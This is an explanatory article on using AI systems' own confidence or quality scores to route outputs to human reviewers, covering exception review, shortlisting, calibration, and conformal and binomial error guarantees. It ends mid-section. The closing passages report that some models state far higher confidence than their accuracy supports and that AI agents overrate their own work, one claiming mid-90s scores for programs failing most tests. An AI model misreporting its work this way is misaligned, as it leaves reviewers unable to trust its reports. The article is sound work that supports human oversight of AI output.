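# When a system's own quality estimate decides which outputs reach human reviewers

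## What does it mean for a quality score to decide which outputs people review?

A quality score is a number that predicts how good a single output of an AI system is. The output might be a translation, an answer to a medical question, an occupation code on a census record or a suspected bug in a program. AI systems now produce more of these than people can read, so organisations use the scores to decide which ones people review. A person reads the outputs on one side of a cut-off score, and the rest are released or discarded without anyone reading them.

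Such a system has four parts. The *generator* is the model that produces outputs. The *quality estimator* assigns the scores and may be the generator itself, a second model or a formula. The *gate* is the rule that turns a score into a decision, usually with a threshold. The *reviewer* is the person who reads what the gate sends on. Some gates have more than one threshold. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* describes a gate with three tiers: predictions above 95% confidence proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% may get further checks or human review, and those below 70% get extensive oversight or a cautious default.

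### Exception review and shortlisting

A quality score can select outputs for human review in two ways. *Exception review* sends the low-scoring outputs to people and releases the rest unread. *Shortlisting* shows people only the high-scoring outputs and discards the rest. The same score can be used either way, but its mistakes have different consequences in each.

A gate makes two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* is a bad output that scores above the threshold, and a *false rejection* is a good output that scores below it. Under exception review, a false pass goes out unread, while a false rejection wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Under shortlisting, a false pass wastes the reviewer's time, while a false rejection is never seen, so whoever wanted that output never learns that it existed.

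The people who run a quality gate see when it wrongly passes an output but not when it wrongly rejects one, which is the more harmful mistake. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that look for bugs in proposed code, discard suspected false positives and rank the remaining findings by severity before a programmer sees them. Engineers mark less than 1% of these findings as incorrect, but that figure covers only what the agents passed on, so it leaves out any real bugs they discarded.

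Two invented cases, each with 1,000 outputs, illustrate this. In the exception-review case, 100 outputs are wrong, and the gate flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. In the shortlisting case, only 20 candidates are good, and the gate passes 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that score above the threshold, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those outputs.

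| | Exception review | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad outputs | 900 good, 100 bad | 20 good, 980 bad |
| Above the threshold | 810 good, 20 bad | 18 good, 98 bad |
| Below the threshold | 90 good, 80 bad | 2 good, 882 bad |
| People read | the 170 below | the 116 above |
| Coverage | 83% | 11.6% |
| Selective risk | 2.4% | 84.5% |
| Mistakes nobody sees | 20 errors released | 2 good candidates lost |

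The exception-review gate leaves an error rate of 2.4% in the unread outputs. Had people picked 170 outputs at random, they would have caught about 17 errors and missed 83, leaving an error rate of 10%. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026), which describes a system for cleaning up public data on battery ageing, gives formulas for the remaining error and the human effort. The error rate in the whole collection is selective risk (the error rate among unread outputs) times coverage (the share left unread), here 2%, assuming that reviewers correct every error in what they read. Human effort is proportional to one minus coverage.

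The shortlisting gate has a much higher selective risk than the exception-review gate, with 84.5% of the outputs it passes being bad. This is because bad candidates outnumber good ones 49 to 1 before the gate is applied. The gate is actually stricter, letting through 10% of the bad outputs where the exception-review gate lets through 20%. A reader of the shortlist finds something good about once in six tries, compared with once in fifty without the gate. That level of risk may be acceptable in a search for rare successes, but it would be unacceptable in a payments system.

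Where should the threshold stand, then? It depends on the costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for exception review. Suppose that an output is right with probability *q*, that a released error costs *L*, that a review costs *c*, and that an error remains after review with probability *r*. Releasing the output unread costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper exactly when

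*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves a 2% chance of error, and each released error costs $100. People should then review every output whose chance of being right is below 93%. If an error costs $1,000, the cut-off rises to 97.5%, and if it costs only $5, no output is worth reviewing. A single threshold for everything is therefore hard to defend, and BatteryLake sets stricter thresholds for a battery's chemistry and capacity than for descriptive details.

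*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) does the corresponding calculation for OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which shows programmers suspected bugs. The aim is to choose findings that maximise the probability of being correct times the cost saved, minus the cost of human verification, minus the probability of being incorrect times the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug wastes ten hours if nobody catches it, checking a finding takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A finding is then worth showing if its chance of being real exceeds 2 in 11, or about 18%. OpenAI's team accepted that the tool would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that programmers bypass a noisy tool.

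### Where the scores come from

Several kinds of score come from the generator itself. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The *token probabilities* of an answer can be averaged or otherwise combined into a score with almost no extra computation. *Stated confidence* is the model's response when asked how sure it is. In one template from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model is shown its own answer and asked for a number from 0 to 100; in a variant, it is asked whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to "true". *Agreement between repeated samples* measures how closely the model's answers match when it is asked the same question several times.

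*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods from these families, ten based on token probabilities, thirteen on agreement and four on stated confidence. None of these families measures correctness directly. Developers train language models to predict the next token, which *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes is a different task from estimating whether a finished answer is right. A model that makes the same mistake every time will score perfectly on agreement even though its answers are wrong.

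Studies also disagree about which of these methods is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which stated confidence beat sampled probabilities in one study, token probabilities did better on less common questions in another, and agreement beat stated confidence in a third. Its own experiments suggest one reason is that the method that looks better can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

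Other scores come from outside the generator. Developers train a *reward model* on human preferences so that it gives higher numbers to outputs people would favour. An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to grade or verify an output. A *no-reference metric* computes a quality score without a correct answer or an original to compare against. Machine translation has long had such metrics, and *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow* (Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues) describes a gate that uses a score threshold to decide whether a machine translation can go out as it is or needs a human editor.

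### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two separate senses. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often outputs are correct. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks good outputs above bad ones, whatever its absolute values.

An estimator can easily be well calibrated without separating right outputs from wrong ones, or separate them well without being calibrated. In the earlier pile of 1,000 outputs, 900 of which are right, an estimator that scores every output 0.9 is perfectly calibrated because 90% of the outputs are right. But it is useless as a gate, since no threshold can separate outputs that all have the same score. An estimator that gives every right output 0.6 and every wrong output 0.5 separates them perfectly at a threshold of 0.55. Its scores are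 badly calibrated, though, because outputs scored 0.6 are always right and outputs scored 0.5 never are.

Researchers commonly measure calibration by the *expected calibration error*. They sort outputs into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of outputs that are correct, and average the gaps, weighted by band size. The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often someone would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The constant score of 0.9 has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, while the two-valued score has a calibration error of 0.41 and an AUROC of 1.

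Real estimators can also be well calibrated but rank outputs poorly. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a detector for a rare fault in language models whose calibration error was below 0.02 and whose AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, depending on the model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) tested a verification step on medical multiple-choice questions. The step pulled all the confidence scores towards the model's actual accuracy. This removed much of the overconfidence but left the ranking no better, or slightly worse, so the improved calibration did not make the scores better at selecting outputs for review.

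If a team can read 170 outputs a day and reads the 170 with the lowest scores, the score only needs to rank outputs well. If the team wants to apply Lonkar's rule or OpenAI's formula, the score needs to be a calibrated probability, because one that only ranks well will set the threshold in the wrong place.

How well a score discriminates also depends on which outputs it has to tell apart. Exception review generally compares outputs for different tasks, while a shortlist may have to compare many answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions and ten answers to each. On the easy question, nine answers are right and all ten get a score of 1. On the hard question, one answer is right and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because the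 score only distinguishes the easy question from the hard one.

The same team then tested four scoring methods based on token probabilities on five reasoning models, using mathematics and science questions. With every model and method, the scores were better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four methods were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers. Such a score could work tolerably as an exception-review gate but be nearly useless for choosing among different answers to the same question.

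### Gates in use

Gates exist because systems produce more outputs than people can review. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes this problem from the view of a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, an open-source software project. The queue of proposed code changes grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and AI agents almost certainly wrote many of them from short prompts. Creating such a change takes much less effort than reviewing it.

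The US Census Bureau uses exception review on a large scale. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bureau assigns standard industry and occupation codes to more than two million written job descriptions a year. Clerks handled all of them until 2012. An automatic coder then took over part of the work, but about 70% of cases still went to clerks. In late 2025 the bureau introduced a language model that it had trained on descriptions clerks had already coded. The model attaches a probability to each code, and the bureau chose a threshold of 0.82 because that gives an error rate of about 6%, the maximum it allows its clerks. The share of cases in which the machine assigns both codes rose from 28% to 52%, and 500,000 fewer cases a year go to clerks.

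A threshold of 0.82 is the lowest score at which a code is released without review. Most released codes score higher, so the threshold does not imply that 18% of them are wrong. If the 6% error rate holds for the cases that bypass the clerks, about 60,000 records a year contain an error that nobody reviews. The bureau argues that clerks would be allowed as many errors.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which codes reports of workplace injuries, set its threshold by testing several candidates. For each one, staff used the machine's code when its score was above the threshold and the human's code when it was below, then compared the combined set with a gold standard. They chose the threshold that gave the best overall quality. This procedure does not assume that the human is always right. In 2014 the machine assigned 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. By the 2023 survey,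 it assigned between 72% and 89% of the codes of each type, according to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software is closer to shortlisting. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws from its Claude models by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The company gives priority to flaws of critical or high severity, and before outside review the only severity rating is generally the model's own. Unreviewed candidates stay in a queue, but as long as human triage limits the pace, the effect is much the same as discarding them.

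That 94.2% does not apply to the unreviewed candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) noted of an earlier count that the reviewed candidates were probably not chosen at random, so their success rate may describe only the strongest candidates. Outside assessors and maintainers also rated 13 of 27 published flaws as less severe than the model had, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings held.

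*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work and measured what share of the output a person must check to keep the remaining errors within 1%. With no stated confidence, the share was 100%, because a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. When the models had to cite sources and state a confidence, it fell to 49%, and the error limit held on fresh cases in 17 of 20 configurations. On one task, summarising real public filings, the AUROC was 0.520, so using the score to decide what to skip would have been little better than choosing at random.

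A gate fails most plainly when its score is wrong, either in how it ranks outputs or in the probabilities it assigns. A gate can also fail when conditions change. Formal guarantees on the error rate above a threshold depend on assumptions about future outputs, and a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to tune the gate and the data it meets in use, can violate those assumptions. Finally, the selection process can favor outputs that the score overrates. Under *best-of-n*, a system generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which may be excellent or may just be the one the estimator overrates most.

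## What can be guaranteed about the outputs that pass a confidence threshold?

A team can guarantee a limit on the error rate among outputs that score above a threshold, even when the score is a poor estimate of quality. People must first check a random sample of outputs, and the outputs released later must come from the same source as that sample. The guarantee covers the released outputs as a group, so any single output may still be wrong, and some kinds of output may be wrong far more often than the limit.

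### The trade-off between coverage and error

The theory predates language models and began with classifiers that could decline to answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the best rule for such a system is to reject a case when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the system should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. Lonkar's rule for exception review is Chow's rule with an allowance for errors that remain after review.

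With *c* = 0.2, the system answers whenever its chance of being right is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96. The score only has to put each case on the correct side of 0.8.

Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, but they almost never are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that his rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

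Costs can also be hard to state, such as how much reviewer time it is worth spending to avoid publishing one wrong medical summary. A team may find it easier to fix the highest error rate it will accept and release as many outputs as possible, or to fix the number of outputs it must release and minimise the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that these two goals and Chow's lead to the same strategy. The system ranks cases by their chance of error and applies a single cutoff, sometimes deciding at random for cases exactly on it. Any score that ranks the cases correctly is therefore good enough, provided that the team can find the cutoff.

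A confidence threshold that meets a target for the average error rate can still let through individual outputs with a much higher chance of error. For example, a gate with a 2% target could release 900 outputs that each have a 1% chance of being wrong and 100 that each have an 11% chance, because the expected total is 20 errors in 1,000 outputs.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this relation the *risk-coverage trade-off*. Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and the pairs for all thresholds trace a curve. They also considered when zero errors can be guaranteed. Even in an idealised setting where one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, there are distributions of cases on which any method that guarantees zero errors for linear classifiers must reject everything, so a usable guarantee has to allow some errors.

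### Certifying an error rate from a checked sample

Both coverage and selective risk depend on a distribution that nobody can observe, so a team has to estimate them. The share of errors in a checked sample is not a safe limit, because the sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure that allows for luck:

1. Take a random sample of cases that the model did not train on, and label each of the model's answers right or wrong. This is the *calibration set*.
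2. Sort the answers by score and pick a candidate threshold in the middle.
3. Count the answers above the threshold and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one.
5. Keep halving the range, then report the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose *n* answers score above the threshold and *k* of them are wrong. The bound *b* is the solution of

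∑ⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*, and δ is the accepted chance of being misled. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. At any higher rate, a sample this good would turn up with a probability below δ.

If 300 outputs pass and none is wrong, the equation becomes (1 − *b*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for 95% confidence, so *b*, the bound on the error rate, is 0.99%. Even without any errors, a sample of 300 can show only that the error rate is below 1% at that confidence level. If 3 of the 300 are wrong, the observed error rate is 1% but the bound is 2.56%.

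Certifying a low error rate requires many labeled outputs. To certify a limit of 2% when the observed rate is 1%, a team needs about 600 passing outputs in its calibration set. To certify a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 with no errors. These counts include only outputs above the threshold, so if half of all outputs pass, the team needs to label twice as many.

All these figures assume one threshold, fixed in advance. A team that tries several and keeps the best is more likely to get a false certificate by chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the formula for independent tests. If each of *N* tests has a 5% chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, or 40% for ten tests. Thresholds tried on one sample are not independent, but the *Bonferroni correction*,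 which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, works in either case. With ten thresholds, each must pass at 0.5%, which raises the bound for 3 errors in 300 from 2.56% to about 3.6%, and the bound for no errors from 0.99% to 1.75%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's halving search tries only 13 thresholds for 5,000 labelled cases. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. They allowed only a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

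| Target error rate | Certified bound | Error rate on new images | Coverage on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

Cutting the error rate from 6.5% to below 1% meant handing about a fifth of the images to someone else.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds the target, and the threshold passes if the data reject that hypothesis. This allows better ways to handle many thresholds, such as *fixed-sequence testing*. The team fixes the order of the thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because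 a threshold that should fail can be certified only if the first such threshold in the order passes by chance.

An invented example with a target of 2% illustrates how much this can matter:

| Threshold | Outputs above it | Errors | Bound, tested in order | Bound, corrected for ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 4 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 9 | 2.2% | 2.8% |

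When the team tests the thresholds in order, it certifies 0.95 and 0.90 and stops at 0.85, so it can use 0.90. With the Bonferroni correction, it can certify none of the three. But fixed-sequence testing can fail if it starts at too high a threshold. If the team had started at 0.99, with only 100 outputs above the threshold and no errors among them, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 2.95%. The test would have failed for lack of data, and the team would have stopped before reaching a threshold that works.

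### Guarantees that hold on average

The binomial methods guarantee that a bad threshold is unlikely. Conformal methods offer a different kind of guarantee, which grew out of *conformal prediction*, a technique for producing a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other kinds of error. Their method needs a loss for each case that can only fall, or stay level, as the threshold becomes stricter. For a gate, a suitable loss is 1 if the output is wrong and released, and 0 otherwise. If *e* of the *n* calibration outputs are wrong and released at some threshold, the method accepts that threshold when

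(*e* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. It then uses the loosest threshold that qualifies. With 999 calibration outputs and a target of 2%, the gate may release up to 19 wrong ones. The added 1 stands for the next output, which the method treats as if it were wrong.

This guarantee limits released errors as a share of all outputs, whereas selective risk is their share of released outputs. The two are close when coverage is high. But if a gate releases only 10% of outputs, a 2% limit on the first share permits a selective risk of 20%, so one in five of the outputs that people read could be wrong.

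The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. In one test, the method set thresholds for software that outlines polyps in medical images, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the polyp area. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The rate was therefore probably above 10% in many individual splits, so a team that calibrates only once could also end up above it.

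*Conformal selection* is closer to what a shortlisting team wants, because it limits the share of bad outputs among those it selects. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied it to the outputs of language and vision models. The method starts with a batch of new outputs and a calibration set whose true quality is known. Each new output gets a *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

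An output has a low *p*-value when bad outputs seldom score as well as it does. Given *m* new outputs, the standard *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* selects the *k* with the lowest *p*-values, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th lowest *p*-value is at most α*k*/*m*.

Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs, 100 new ones and a target of 5%. For each of the 60 highest-scoring new outputs, at most 29 bad calibration outputs score as high or higher, so its *p*-value is at most 0.03. The limit for *k* = 60 is 0.05 × 60/100 = 0.03, so the method selects at least these 60. About 3% of all outputs are bad and score this high, so a batch of 100 should contain about three of them, which is 5% of 60.

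*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal selection to decide which AI-written data labels can skip human annotators. This guarantee also holds on average, and the paper acknowledges that a single run can exceed the target error rate. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.72% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.32% for the other method tested.

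| Method | What it limits | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound (Geifman and El-Yaniv; Learn then Test) | Error rate among released outputs | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for the threshold picked |
| Conformal risk control | Released errors as a share of all outputs, or another loss that never rises as the gate gets stricter | Holds on average over calibration sets and new outputs |
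| Conformal selection | Share of bad outputs among those selected from a batch | Holds on average over calibration sets and batches |

When a team will calibrate a confidence threshold once and use it for months, the binomial guarantee is more useful because it applies to the specific threshold in use and limits the error rate among the released outputs.

### Choosing thresholds for language models

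Conformal risk control cannot limit selective risk directly, because selective risk may rise or fall as the confidence threshold gets stricter. As Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, excluding a wrong answer lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, while excluding a right answer raises it. The 2022 paper on conformal risk control had already proved that, for losses that can move either way, its algorithm can produce an average loss close to the worst possible value, whatever the target.

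Several papers from 2026 try to get round this. They commonly start by giving each released answer a loss of 1 − α if it is wrong and −α if it is right, and each withheld answer a loss of 0. The selective risk is within the target α exactly when the average loss is zero or less. This loss can still rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) compares two repairs. The first replaces each answer's loss with the highest loss it would have at any stricter threshold, which keeps the full guarantee but is useless for a gate. Every right answer is withheld at a strict enough threshold, so its loss becomes 0 instead of −α. Right answers then can't offset wrong ones, and no threshold can pass. The second repair applies the same operation to the average loss. It is far less conservative, but its guarantee holds only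 in the limit of very large calibration sets.

Lin and Dong chose the second repair. With a target error rate of 15%, they accepted 46.2% of answers to conversational questions, with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% of answers to medical exam questions, with an average error rate of 13.8%. They kept 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than a method with a firm guarantee. However, that method used Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is very loose for small error rates. For 3 errors in 300, it gives an upper limit of 8.1%, while the exact binomial calculation gives 2.56%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how many answers a method must reject to give a firm guarantee.

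*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to more kinds of loss. It shows that the original method's proof depends on *stability*, meaning that the chosen threshold performs about as well when one calibration case is removed. Losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes ensure this perfectly. For other losses, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how unstable the threshold is.

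*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier rule for choosing the threshold does not guarantee that selective risk stays within its target. That rule, which some of the same researchers published the same year, picks the loosest threshold at which the calibration data satisfy the risk constraint with a small margin. For a constructed case with 25 calibration answers and a target of 20%, an exact calculation gives a true selective risk of 20.8%.

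The replacement method starts from a threshold that has passed a separate test with room to spare, and loosens it only as far as that margin allows. The method can be very cautious. On a set of common-sense questions with a target error rate of 20%, it kept 77.5% of one model's answers, although the model's error rate on nearly all the questions was only 16%. Choosing the starting threshold by a different rule, also fixed in advance, raised the share kept to 99.97%. On trivia questions with a smaller model, the method kept 0.4% of the answers, while the uncertified rule kept 34.7% with an error rate just under the target.

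Wang's team also ran Learn then Test, a 2021 method that limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold. It kept more answers than the team's best method in 51 of 60 comparisons, tied in three and kept fewer in six. The two methods offer different guarantees and use labels differently, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a team setting a threshold for a language model has good reason to start with Learn then Test.

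### What keeps a guarantee valid

These guarantees hold even when the score is poor, because the calculations count real errors among outputs that people have checked. The score only determines which outputs land above the threshold. If the score is pure noise and the generator has a 10% error rate, the true error rate above every threshold is also 10%. A team with a 2% target will then almost always find that no threshold passes and will have to send everything to reviewers, which reduces its coverage to zero but doesn't lead it to release errors.

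Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure always returns a threshold and a bound, but they note that with a badly skewed score the bound can be far from the target. The bound still holds, but teams have to check it rather than assume it matches the target. Huang and colleagues compared three scores on photographs and found that two clearly separated right labels from wrong ones and one did not. All three could support a valid guarantee, but with the weak score the method accepted far fewer of the correct labels.

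The guarantees depend on *exchangeability*. Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change the probabilities, so that nothing about a case depends on whether it came before or after calibration. The binomial methods make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. If a team has a fixed pile of 100,000 outputs and labels a random 1,000, exchangeability holds by design. If it labels January's outputs and runs the gate in June, nothing ensures that exchangeability holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to some kinds of distribution shift, but their basic guarantee does not cover such shifts.

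The team can also break the condition by changing the system. The certified number applies only to one combination of generator, score, threshold and way of producing outputs. A new version of the generator may make mistakes that don't appear in the old calibration set. A new version of the quality estimator may score the same outputs differently, so that a threshold of 0.9 lets through a different group.

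The guarantee depends just as much on the number of attempts per task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are impossible. On an easy task, each output has a 90% chance of being right and scoring above the threshold. On an impossible task, every output is wrong, but each has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. All other outputs score below it. With one output per task, 1,000 tasks yield 450 right outputs and 5 wrong ones above the threshold, a selective risk of 1.1%. If the team switches to best-of-n and keeps the highest-scoring of 100 outputs per task, nearly all 500 easy tasks yield a right output. But each impossible task now has a 63% chance that at least one of its 100 wrong outputs passes, so about 317 wrong outputs pass as well. The selective risk rises to 39%, even though the generator, score and threshold are the same. To restore the guarantee, the team would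 have to recalibrate on outputs chosen from 100 attempts.

The guarantee also depends on the labels, because it limits the rate at which a team's labellers would mark an output wrong. If they overlook half of the wrong outputs, a certified limit of 2.56% corresponds to a true limit of about 5.1%, and adding calibration data will not reveal the difference. The definition of "right" can also be loose. In Gui and colleagues' question-answering tests, an answer counted as good if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.3. An answer can reach that score and still get the key fact wrong. The method therefore guaranteed a limit on answers with too little overlap, which is weaker than a limit on false answers.

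### Subgroups and rejected outputs

A gate can meet its limit on the overall error rate while the error rate for one group is much higher. Suppose a gate with a 2% limit releases 1,000 outputs, 20 of them with errors. If 50 of those outputs concern one group of patients and 15 of the 50 are wrong, the error rate is 30% for that group and about 0.5% for the remaining outputs.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that confidence thresholds can widen accuracy gaps between groups. They tested five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently classify untreated patients, who have no tube, as healthy.

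On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the threshold became stricter. When the task was to judge how two sentences relate, keeping only the most confident half of the outputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the threshold rose. The model assigned higher confidence to its mistakes in that group than to its correct answers, so a stricter threshold removed the correct answers first. Stricter thresholds helped every group when models were trained to be about equally accurate across groups, but such training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

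Another option is to guarantee an error limit for each group separately. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange questions in a tree by subject and difficulty and give each branch its own threshold, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of branches. When they changed the mix of groups, a single overall threshold broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, two of their three models stayed within the limit for every group in all 500 trials on a set of school science questions, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the models either declined to answer anything or, in one case, still exceeded the limit slightly.

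The chance of a false certificate may be higher than the method's guarantee states, because the method tries 100 thresholds within each group and keeps the loosest that passes, but corrects only for the number of groups. Learn then Test was designed to solve this multiple-testing problem.

Certifying each group separately also requires much more data. To certify with 95% confidence that the error rate across all passing outputs is below 1%, a team needs at least 299 passing outputs with no errors. To certify the same limit for each of five groups at once, the team needs at least 459 error-free outputs in every group, or 2,295 in all. These certificates don't cover any group the team didn't identify.

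A limit on errors among released outputs does not limit how many good outputs the gate rejects, since a gate that releases nothing satisfies any error limit. Gui and colleagues call the share of good outputs that their method selects its *power*, which they try to make large but do not guarantee. With the best rule available, power depends on how well the score separates good outputs from bad ones.

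A team that fears losing good outputs can instead put an upper bound on the share of them that the gate rejects, by calibrating on good outputs alone. If 59 good outputs all score above the threshold, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the gate rejects fewer than 5% of good ones. But in the shortlisting example from the previous section, only 2% of candidates were good, so people would have to check about 2,950 candidates to find 59 good ones, including the low scorers that the gate was supposed to save them from checking.

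## When does a stated confidence stop matching the true error rate?

The guarantees described above hold even for a poor score, because people have counted the errors in a random sample. A team that skips the counting has to assume that an answer marked 95% has a 5% chance of being wrong. That assumption is roughly right for some current models on some tasks, but for others the real error rate is several times what the score implies. Even a score that matched the error rate in testing can stop matching it when the inputs or the model's settings change.

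### Current models on ordinary tasks

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models the work of a junior financial analyst. Each model answered 41 questions from a folder of synthetic documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes, and stated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. It answered each question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with those documents mixed in with many others.

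OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its average stated confidence in that band was 98%, but only 83% of those answers were right in the easier condition, which supplied only the relevant documents, and 81% in the harder one, which buried them in other material. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same band. Its stated confidence averaged 94.5% in the easier condition, where 94.8% of the answers were right, and 93.5% in the harder one, where 88.9% were right. Fable was less well calibrated between 80% and 89%, where only about 65% of its answers were right in both conditions, though that band contained just 46 answers.

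The grading somewhat overstates these gaps. A program checked whether each answer contained the expected text and rejected some correct answers written in another form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When Sánchez added the missing equivalents, 46 of about 1,470 answers changed from wrong to right. Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the harder condition had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

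Software shows a similar spread. In a preliminary side study in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), AI agents tried to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and graded their own work. Hidden tests measured how much of the program worked. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes claiming a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half the tests.

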